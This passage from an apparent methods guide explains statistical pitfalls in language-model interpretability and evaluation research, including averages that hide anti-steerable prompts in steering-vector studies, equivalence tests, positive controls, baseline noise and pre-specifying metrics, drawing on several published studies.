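This rule keeps an unsteered model from earning credit for doing nothing. Such a model typically writes a fluent answer to the question and doesn't mention the concept, which earns 0, 2 and 2. An ordinary mean would give that answer 1.33, more than an answer that partly succeeds on all three. But the rule also hides progress. An answer that improves from (0, 1, 1) to (0, 2, 2) gains nothing, while one more point for the concept raises (0, 2, 2) to 1.5.

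Expected ratings would make the score less abrupt. If the judge's expected rating for the concept rose from 0.2 to 0.4 while the other two ratings stayed at 2, the harmonic mean would rise from 0.50 to 0.86. A whole-number rating for the concept could easily be 0 both times.

AxBench became known for finding that simple baselines steer language models better than sparse autoencoders do, with plain prompting best of all. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. To steer with it, a researcher amplifies one feature, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, a 2026 reply, claims the reverse in its title.

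The two claims are compatible if well-chosen features beat the baselines and typical ones don't. The reversal counts against the harmonic mean only if it appears when the scoring rule changes and the features, autoencoders and steering strengths stay the same. Separate evidence suggests that the choice of features matters a great deal. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) point out that researchers usually choose a feature by the texts that activate it, which is a poor guide to what the model writes when they amplify it. Leaving out features with little effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold and made sparse autoencoders competitive with supervised methods.

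The autoencoder's training data also matters. Makelov and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders trained on data for a particular task did better on tests of that task than general-purpose ones. A researcher could isolate the effect of the scoring rule, without any new steering, by recomputing the scores from the three separate ratings of the answers each method has already produced.

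## Averages that hide opposite effects

Most of the scores discussed so far are averages over many prompts. An average can stay at zero even when an intervention affects most of them. Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector and reads the logit difference between "yes" and "no" on 100 prompts, each of which started with "yes" at 50%:

| Prompts | Change in logit difference | Probability of "yes" |
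|---|---|---|
| 40 | +1 | 50% to 73% |
| 40 | −1 | 50% to 27% |
| 20 | 0 | 50% to 50% |
| Average of all 100 | 0 | 50% to 50% |

The vector changed the model's preference on 80 prompts, but both averages are exactly what a vector with no effect would give. The shifts have a standard deviation of about 0.9 logits, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from roughly −0.18 to +0.18, which makes the null result look solid. The researcher could conclude that the average effect is small, but not that the vector does nothing. Testing more prompts would only narrow the interval around zero.

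If the researcher samples only one answer per prompt in each arm, counting the answers can't reveal the effect. Because "yes" starts at 50%, the two answers will differ on about 50 prompts, 25 in each direction. A vector that does nothing would produce the same result, so more prompts of the same kind wouldn't help. Detecting the shift from 50% to 73% on a single prompt takes about 66 answers to that prompt in each arm.

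The two averages agree only because of the starting probabilities of "yes". If "yes" had started at 1% on every prompt, each rise would have added 1.7 percentage points and each fall would have removed 0.6. The average probability would then have risen by 0.4 points, while the mean logit difference stayed at zero.

A mean above zero can also hide opposite effects on individual prompts. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, gives an example from a dataset about belief in gun rights. As the steering strength increased, the average probability of the intended answer rose smoothly, but the curves for individual prompts diverged. On a significant fraction of prompts, steering lowered that probability.

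### A slope for every prompt

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this spread on 40 datasets, most of them about a trait or belief such as narcissism or an interest in science. They used Contrastive Activation Addition on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, with multiple-choice questions. For each test prompt they did the following:

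1. Add the vector at seven strengths λ, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5.
2. At each strength, read m(λ), the logit of the option that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other option.
3. Fit a straight line to the seven values. Its slope is the prompt's steerability.

Because the strengths are symmetrical around zero, the slope is

steerability = Σ λ × m(λ) / Σ λ²

where the bottom sum is 7. A steerability of 2 means that each unit of strength adds about two logits in favour of the behaviour. If the slope is negative, the vector does the opposite of what the researcher intended, and Tan and colleagues call the prompt anti-steerable.

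Steerability varied widely within every dataset. Every dataset had some prompts with negative steerability, and in several almost half the prompts did. The slopes usually formed a single broad cluster in datasets with high median steerability, but more often formed two in datasets with a low median, and in some datasets one of the two was negative. This variation isn't visible in the averaged curve, because its slope is just the average of the individual slopes.

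A poor choice of layer doesn't seem to explain the weak results on some datasets. When Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on each model's ten worst datasets, the best layer was nearly always the one they had already used.

The slope can also hide an effect. If a prompt's logit difference rises equally at strengths of +1.5 and −1.5, its steerability is zero even though the vector affected it both times. Tan and colleagues found that the error of the fitted line was often larger than the slope, so many of the curves are far from straight. They still consider the slope a reasonable first approximation.

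### When half the prompts go the wrong way

An anti-steerable share near 50% is hard to interpret, because a vector unrelated to the behaviour would still change the logits and might well raise the score on about half the prompts and lower it on the rest. A researcher can distinguish real opposite effects from this kind of noise by running random vectors of the same length and comparing the sizes of the shifts.

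A third of the shifts can be negative even if there is only one kind of prompt. This happens, for example, when the shifts follow a single bell curve with a mean 0.43 standard deviations above zero. The two clusters that Tan and colleagues saw are better evidence of distinct groups.

Opposite effects can also come from how the score's sign is defined. Suppose a vector raises the logit of A relative to B by one on every prompt, and the score is the logit of the matching option minus the logit of the other. If A is the matching option on half the prompts and B on the other half, the score rises by one on the first half and falls by one on the second. The mean change is zero, and the vector seems to have opposite effects on the two halves, even though it did the same thing on every prompt. Scoring every prompt as A minus B would show a uniform rise of one.

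Something like this happened in Tan and colleagues' data, although they had balanced the letters when making their vectors. The dataset about accepting a new neutral goal was easier to steer when the matching option was B, and one about the model knowing that it is a language model was easier to steer when it was A. Across datasets, prompts also tended to be easier to steer when the matching answer was "Yes". These two factors explained much of the spread in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others. Adjusting the model's starting logits wouldn't remove the bias, because the bias is in how far steering moves the logits.

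### Predicting unreliable vectors

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for signs in the training data that a steering vector would be unreliable. They used 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, making each vector from 250 prompts and testing it on 500 others. They measured how much the vector changed each prompt's logit difference.

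They also wrote the training prompts in seven ways, some with added instructions or worked examples. All seven gave a positive average effect, and none was clearly the best. About a third of the test prompts moved in the wrong direction, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis on the same experiments, gives a breakdown, with ranges that cover the seven ways of writing the prompts:

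| Datasets | Mean change in logit difference | Prompts moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Six most steerable | 2.12 to 3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| All 36 | Positive | 29% to 43% |
| Six least steerable | Negative for some versions | About half |

Even the best group therefore had a substantial minority of reversals.

The explanation in both works is that a steering vector is itself an average that can hide disagreement. Each training pair gives one difference between activations, and the vector is the mean of these differences. If they point in similar directions, the mean is nearly as long as a typical difference. If they point in conflicting directions, they partly cancel and the mean is short. On the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the vector, and on the least steerable they were more than four times as long. If the differences are all of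 similar length, these ratios imply an average cosine similarity with the vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. (A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.)

The other predictor was how well the training activations for matching and non-matching answers separated along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto the vector and found that the two groups overlapped on the least steerable datasets. Across the 36 datasets, closer agreement in direction and better separation were both associated with larger effects and fewer reversals.

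Closer agreement between the individual differences doesn't always produce a better steering vector, though. According to the thesis, adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better. This may be because every pair then contained the same added text, which would give the differences a shared direction even if that direction had little to do with the behaviour.

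The predictors also apply to whole datasets, not single prompts. Which datasets were easy to steer was largely the same for vectors made in different ways for the same behaviour, with rank correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of vectors. Which prompts responded well varied much more between vectors, and the results for the vector made with worked examples alone were negatively correlated with those for many of the others. A prompt that one vector moves the wrong way may move the right way with another, so being anti-steerable isn't a fixed property of the prompt. These results all come from one model and multiple-choice answers.

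### Prompts that resist steering

A prompt can also fail to respond to steering. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) report that about a quarter of their prompts resist steering at standard strengths. They call these prompts anti-steerable too, but they mean that the logit difference doesn't shift meaningfully, not that it reverses. They count a shift as effective if it is at least 0.2 logits in the intended direction, and acknowledge that nobody has established how large a shift has to be to matter. At a strength of 8, almost every prompt shifts, but the text is often incoherent or off topic.

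Becker and colleagues tested vectors made from each of ten datasets on all ten datasets, using a method that adapts the strength to the prompt. The most successful vector for each dataset, which often came from a different dataset, moved nearly three quarters of prompts at least slightly in the intended direction. The other quarter or so either didn't move or moved the wrong way, and that looks like a best case. With each dataset's own vector, the share of prompts that moved in the intended direction averages 57% with adapted strengths and 46% with a constant strength, based on the results in their tables. Choosing the best of ten vectors by its results also makes it look better than it would on new prompts.

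Some resistance to steering may just mean that the strength is wrong. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) steered three models of about two or three billion parameters towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, and a judge labelled the answers. The range of strengths that worked varied substantially between concepts and between steering methods. An average at one strength can therefore combine concepts that needed stronger steering with concepts for which the steering had already damaged the text.

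Prompts made less difference than concepts in that study, whereas Tan and colleagues found a wide spread between prompts. This may be because a judge's label on a written answer is coarser than a logit difference and wouldn't register many small reversals. The study also excluded cases where the unsteered answer already showed the concept, such as an academic tone in a summary of an academic paper. Otherwise, they would count as successes even if the vector had no effect.

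Opposite effects can also cancel across models. In the 14-model test of concept injection, the mean score was close to zero, but some models had large positive scores and others had large negative ones. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found no improvement in many of them and a decline in some. One method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the predictions of late and early layers. On one score from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the original Llama 7B from 0.26 to 0.32 but lowered Qwen 2 72B from 0.44 to 0.39.

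### Looking behind the mean

Pairing the two arms already gives the researcher a difference in score for each prompt. The researcher can then easily report the share of prompts whose scores rose and the share whose scores fell, counting only changes above a stated size.

The research note on population averages recommends reporting the variance beside the mean. In the invented case, a reader who saw a standard deviation of 0.9 next to a mean of zero could see that the intervention had some effect. A histogram of the differences is more informative, because it can distinguish two separate clusters from one wide bell curve with the same variance.

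When a study already contains different kinds of prompt, the researcher can report results for each kind separately. The research note describes a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important for the naming task from the patching studies. The dataset has two variants, one with the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to") and one with it second ("When Mary and John went"). The feature's activations showed that it was involved only in the first variant. If such a feature added one logit in that variant and nothing in the other, its average effect over an even mixture would be half a logit, and a reader would conclude that it plays a modest part in every sentence.

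Researchers who build a dataset from templates know each item's template variant and the letter of its matching option in advance, so they can define subgroups by either one before running any experiments.

Subgroups that a researcher finds after seeing the results are more suspect. In the discussion below the note, its author warns that testing many explanations for the spread "looks like p-hacking", which means searching through analyses until one gives a significant result. Removing prompts until the variance falls has the same problem. Each extra test raises the chance of at least one false positive, which reaches 64% with 20 independent subgroups. It would also be circular to pick out the 40 prompts that rose and report that they rose by one logit on average.

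Held-out prompts can test whether a subgroup found by searching is real. The researcher searches one half of the prompts, writes down a rule for which prompts belong to the subgroup, and tests that rule once on the other half. The rule must not depend on the outcome, so it can be "the repeated name comes first" but not "the prompts that rose". Testing a vector on prompts that weren't used to make it, as Braun did, isn't enough, because the subgroup could still come from a search through the test prompts.

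Reserving prompts for confirmation makes the final test less precise. If 250 of 500 test prompts are reserved and a quarter of those belong to the subgroup, the final test has about 62 prompts. With shifts that have a standard deviation of 2 logits, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.7 logits, so the test would often miss a real reversal of half a logit.

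## What a null result can claim

If that final test finds nothing, the researcher has learned only that any reversal was probably too small for 62 prompts to reveal. The words "no effect" leave this out. To judge what a null result rules out, a reader needs to know:

- the metric, including how the researcher turned the model's output into a score;
- the baseline score without the intervention, which shows any floor or ceiling;
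- the number of independent prompts, not just the number of answers;
- a confidence interval for the effect;
- the minimum detectable effect for the comparison that the claim rests on;
- the result of a positive control, a case with a known effect that shows whether the measurement could have detected anything.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) reports most of these. Chun and Elkins tested whether emotional stories sway language models that must apply fixed rules to loans, grade appeals and emergency triage. In one case the rules require a credit score of 680 and the applicant has 672, so the model should refuse the loan. They added either a vivid account of the applicant's hardship or an equally long passage on something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden, and compared the approval rates. The main comparison has eight models and 14,618 answers, but only nine cases.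 That many answers give a precise estimate for those nine cases, but nine is a small number to represent institutional decisions in general.

The minimum detectable effect should be calculated for the same comparison as the claim. Chun and Elkins report a minimum detectable effect of 44 percentage points for a comparison with 20 answers per arm, but their main claim pools about 7,300 answers per arm. The rules require approval in three of the nine cases. If the models approve about a third of requests, the formula for two independent rates gives a minimum detectable effect of about 2 points for the pooled comparison. A reader who applied the 44-point figure to the pooled result would dismiss a fairly sensitive test.

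### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of an ordinary significance test, so that the researcher has to show that the effect is smaller than a stated size:

1. Before seeing the results, choose the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest change that would matter in practice.
2. Use it to set a margin on both sides of zero.
3. Estimate the effect and its confidence interval.
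4. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

If the true effect is exactly at the edge of the margin, a 95% interval will wrongly fall inside the margin at most 2.5% of the time. A 90% interval raises this error rate to the usual 5%, so an equivalence test with a 95% interval is stricter.

Chun and Elkins chose a margin of 3 percentage points, which they justified by what real institutions tolerate: differences of 4 to 5 points in loan approval rates before a US regulator sees a disparity, about 5% disagreement in triage, and 2 to 3% in the rounding of grades. Over all models, emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The interval lies inside the margin, so the test passes, as it would with a margin of 2 points.

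They then grouped the models by training method. One group contained only Claude Haiku 4.5, with an estimate of −0.4 and an interval from −4.5 to +3.7. This result is inconclusive because the data are compatible both with no effect and with a fall of 4 points, which is more than the margin allows. Chun and Elkins take the four groups' results as a sign that robustness holds across training methods, because every interval contains zero. But every interval also extends beyond their own margin, so none of the groups passes.

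| Comparison | 95% interval, in points | Contains zero? | Inside ±3? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | −1.7 to +1.4 | yes | yes | equivalent |
| Claude, grouped by training method | −4.5 to +3.7 | yes | no | inconclusive |
| Mistral-7B | −4.5 to −0.5 | no | no | an effect, perhaps large enough to matter |

An effect can also be detectable and still too small to matter. In an extra set of immigration cases, emotional stories raised approvals by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin.

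A confidence interval covers only sampling error, and missing answers may also have biased the Mistral result. Mistral failed to return a usable answer more often with the neutral text than with the emotional one. Chun and Elkins calculate that the missing answers alone could have shifted the result by up to 5.8 points, so they treat it as only suggestive.

Claude passes in another comparison, where its interval runs from −1.9 to +1.5. Treating the emotional and neutral answers as two unrelated samples gives roughly the wider interval. The narrower one probably comes from pairing answers to the same case, though this is an inference from the published figures.

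Planning an equivalence test takes a different formula from planning a search for an effect. If the true effect is zero, a 95% interval has an 80% chance of falling inside the margin when the margin is 3.24 standard errors wide on each side. For two independent samples with the same rate p, the number of answers needed in each arm is

n = 10.5 × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

where 10.5 is 3.24 squared. With a rate of one third and a margin of 3 points, this comes to about 5,200. A single model in the study supplied fewer than 1,000 answers per arm, so without matching it had little chance of passing.

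The interval and the margin also have to be on the same scale. Chun and Elkins fitted a logistic model and got an interval from −0.054 to +0.048, which they describe as ±5%. But effects in a logistic model are in logits, and a shift of 0.054 logits changes a probability by less than 1.5 percentage points. Their null result is therefore stronger than their description suggests, since an effect of 5 percentage points would be outside their margin.

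They also report a Bayes factor of 18.7, meaning the data are 18.7 times as probable if there is no effect as under an alternative based on the effects found in people. The factor ranged from 6.2 to 62.5, depending on the effect size assumed in the alternative. A Bayes factor of this kind doesn't replace a margin, because data from a tiny but real effect would also favour "no effect" over "an effect as large as in people".

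### Could the measurement have detected anything?

As a positive control, Chun and Elkins changed a decisive fact, for instance by raising the credit score from 672 to 700. The models responded correctly 82% of the time overall. The rate was at least 97% in four of the financial and medical cases, but only 44% and 55% in two of the academic cases. In those two, the fact that emotional stories had no effect is weaker evidence of sound judgement, because the models often failed to respond even to facts that should have changed the decision.

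A control with a very large effect has limited value. Changing the credit score shows that a model can reverse its decision, but not that the experiment would detect a shift of 3 points. A better control has an effect close to the smallest one the experiment needs to detect.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether training Qwen3-8B on its own answers to mathematics problems teaches it to solve problems that it could hardly ever solve before. As a positive control, they used the same training and testing but with answers from a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Of 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, it improved on 8 to 11 after training on the stronger model's answers, depending on the random seed, and on zero to two after self-training. The test could therefore detect gains on such problems, which makes the near-absence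 of gains from self-training informative.

The evidence is weaker on the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved. Over all seeds, the stronger teacher improved performance on five of them and self-training on two, a difference that chance could easily produce. The test had 80% power to detect a success rate of 2.4% on one of these problems. Xu and colleagues therefore treat the result as a bound on how much self-training improved performance on these problems, not as proof that it taught the model nothing.

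A positive control can also fail, and then the null result has no value. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the direction in OLMo-3's activations that tracks refusal lies within a small set of directions that represent moral content. The score was the share of a direction that lies within the set. Known moral directions, each left out of the set before it was scored, got only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile (0.557) of random directions with the same pattern of variation as the activations.

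A direction known to be moral scored no higher than expected by chance, so a low score for refusal couldn't show that refusal is unrelated to morality. The activations at that position varied in only about 15 effective dimensions, so random directions tended to overlap with the moral ones. Reblitz-Richardson now requires four scores before declaring a null result: a floor, a matched set of random directions, the measurement itself and a positive control. How often this protocol misses a failure is unknown, because the paper covers only the failures that someone caught.

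### Measuring what happens when nothing changes

An intervention that has no effect can still score above zero. Xu and colleagues examined a common statistic for self-improvement. It is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts after training, counting only those it failed in all 128 attempts before. When they computed it for two runs of the same model with no training in between, the second run solved 7 of the 25 problems that the first had failed, or 28%, by chance.

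Requiring two successes instead of one excluded all seven problems, which had exactly one each, but it did not bring the baseline to zero. Every training experiment began with an evaluation of the untrained model, so the study contained eleven such evaluations. Across the 110 comparisons of one with another, the stricter statistic averaged 5.8%, with an interval from 3.8% to 7.8%. One self-trained model had scored 4.8%, which looked like a small gain over a baseline of zero but is indistinguishable from no change against the measured baseline.

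The number of baseline runs (runs without the intervention) also matters. Averages over different sets of four runs ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it took nine runs for the average to settle to within 2 points. A single baseline run is therefore a poor estimate of the result to expect when an intervention has no effect.

Greedy decoding needs the same check when the model runs on a shared service. Xu and colleagues repeated the same greedy run on an untrained model with 64 requests in progress at once, and the verdict changed on 16 of 200 problems. When they sent requests one at a time, it changed on 4. An intervention that changed four verdicts in such a setting would be hard to distinguish from no intervention.

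In the study of emotional stories, the model's decision differed between the emotional and neutral versions in 2.9% of matched pairs, with almost equal numbers of changes in each direction. Chun and Elkins attribute these changes to random sampling. A repeated baseline, comparing two runs on the neutral text, would show whether sampling alone produces that many.

### What the design could have detected

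Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, studied software that monitors the tools an AI agent uses. When a tool returns something implausible, such as a negative price, the monitor attaches a warning and a list of alternative tools. Across four models, the monitor raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. Panthi and Abdelfattah then varied the warning to find out which part helped. Replacing a specific diagnosis with a general caution made no detectable difference.

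They simulated the minimum detectable effect for six such null results and got 17 to 23 percentage points. They conclude that none of these results shows equivalence. That is plainly right for the diagnosis. The specific warning did 2.6 points worse than the general one, with an interval from −11.4 to +6.1, so a sizeable loss and a useful gain are both possible.

Another of the six nulls supports a stronger claim than its minimum detectable effect suggests. On tasks with no faulty tools, agents completed 74 of 114 runs with the monitor and 74 without it. The simulated minimum detectable effect was 17 points, but the interval ran only from −5.3 to +5.3. The 17 points are close to what the usual formula gives if success in one arm tells nothing about success in the other. In the data the two arms agreed on nearly every pair, with five runs succeeding only with the monitor and five only without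 it. If the researchers had set a margin of 10 points in advance, this null would have passed. The minimum detectable effect is most useful for planning, while the interval shows which effects the finished experiment leaves open. (An interval based on ten disagreements is only approximate.)

A cautious analysis can also make a null result too easy to get. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) ran 1,772 markets in which teams of three language models, each with some private information, traded on a yes/no question. The theory predicted that several changes, such as longer trading, would not affect the accuracy of the final price. Galanis clustered the standard errors by team, and there were only twelve teams. The resulting standard errors are large, which makes it easy to find no significant effect, the result the theory predicts.

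Galanis simulates the minimum detectable effect for each null result, using the same statistical method as in the main analysis, so readers can tell which nulls rule out a sizeable effect. This is necessary because the metric, log error, is heavily skewed in the main results. Log error is minus the logarithm of the final price of the correct answer, so a perfect market scores zero. The median was 0.09 and the mean 5.2, because some markets ended almost certain of the wrong answer.

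| Measure | Change from three to six rounds of trading | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Median log error | −0.001 | −0.01 to +0.01 |
| Mean log error | −1.8 | −4.4 to +0.8 |

The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. Running six rounds instead of three made almost no difference to the error in the typical market, but the data don't rule out a fall in the mean error large enough to remove most of it. The effect on the mean became significant when Galanis dropped the clustering, although that analysis wrongly treats related markets as independent. So "unaffected by duration" fairly describes the typical market, but the evidence on how often markets go badly wrong is inconclusive.

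Researchers can tell before running an experiment that it won't answer their question. Using data saved from earlier experiments on Llama, Reblitz-Richardson calculated that the interval for a ratio of two effects ran from −2.3 to 4.9. No feasible number of prompts would have narrowed it enough, because the refusal measure was stuck near its maximum. Reblitz-Richardson therefore changed the direction of the intervention instead of running a larger version of the same experiment.

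A small sample can also make an interval look more precise than it is. When GPT-OSS refused all seven harmful requests, Reblitz-Richardson got a bootstrap interval with a width of zero. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data, and resampling seven identical outcomes always gives the same rate. An exact bound is the right choice when the observed rate is 0% or 100%.

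### When a small shift matters

People can reasonably disagree about which margin to choose. With the plain prompt, vgel's "cat" injection raised the probability of "yes" by 0.37 percentage points, or about one extra "yes" per 270 questions on average. Someone who asks the question once will almost certainly get the same answer as before, so "no practical effect" is a fair summary for them.

A service that answers the question a million times would give about 3,700 extra "yes" answers. That may not matter if each one is only a mistaken remark about an injected thought, but the same shift could matter a great deal if it applied to instructions for making a weapon. Similarly, a margin of 3 points would allow a net change of up to 30,000 decisions in a million, which may be tolerable compared with the inconsistency of human officials but too many for a lender that automates all its decisions.

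Sceptics of small shifts also argue, with good reason, that a detectable shift is not much of a discovery, because with enough data almost any disturbance of a network will detectably affect some output. Researchers can address this by comparing the shift with those on control questions and those produced by random vectors. A small shift with one prompt can still be a sign of a large effect with another, as happened with the "cat" injection when vgel added the text on introspection, but the researcher has to run the other prompt to find out.

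The choice of scale can also decide whether a null result holds. A rise of 0.37 percentage points is well within a margin of one point, but the same rise is 1.25 logits, far outside a margin of half a logit. A researcher studying what users will see should set the margin as a share of answers. One studying whether the injection affects the computation should set it in logits, for example by using the shift that random vectors cause.

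### Fixing the metric in advance

Measuring an outcome in several ways protects against relying on a metric that can't detect the effect, but every extra metric, like every extra subgroup, adds another chance of a false positive. With ten independent metrics tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Metrics computed from the same answers are usually correlated, which lowers this figure by an unknown amount.

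The freedom to choose a metric also helps a researcher who hopes to find no effect. If an effect is real and each of ten independent metrics has 80% power to detect it, the chance that at least one shows no significant effect is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A researcher who reported only that metric would be presenting a well-supported effect as a null result.

Researchers should therefore name one primary metric before the run, along with the margin if they plan an equivalence test, and report all the other metrics regardless of the results. If several metrics are equally important, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, each needs a p-value below 0.005, and keeping 80% power takes about 1.7 times as many samples. Xu and colleagues tested 60 problems separately and instead controlled the false discovery rate,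 the expected share of false positives among the problems the test flags. Their main comparisons gave the same results with Bonferroni's correction.

Panthi and Abdelfattah fixed their tasks and main measures before looking at most results, and labelled later analyses as retrospective. In one study, they found after the run that only 58% of the deliberate faults had reached the intended tool. They discarded the run and wrote a new plan, disclosing that they had already seen the first results. Readers can therefore give that study less weight than the ones whose plans came before the results.

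### Rewriting "0 of 400"

"The model cannot detect injections (0 of 400)" claims far more than the replication on Llama-3.1-405B found. "Cannot" turns a count into a statement about ability, and "detect" hides a metric with four conditions. "Injections" stands for two concepts, and the 400 trials covered 20 combinations of settings at a single layer. The babble about "caps" at high strengths is a partial positive control. It shows that the vectors reached the output, but not that the experiment would have registered a modest ability to report them. The replication also didn't measure the probability of "yes", so the count has no bearing on a shift like the one in Qwen. The data support this sentence:

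In 400 trials, the vector for "love" or "all caps" was injected at layer 84 of an eight-bit version of Llama-3.1-405B. No reply met all four of Lindsey's conditions. This result gives 95% upper bounds of about 0.75% on the average success rate and 14% on the rate in any one of the 20 combinations of settings.
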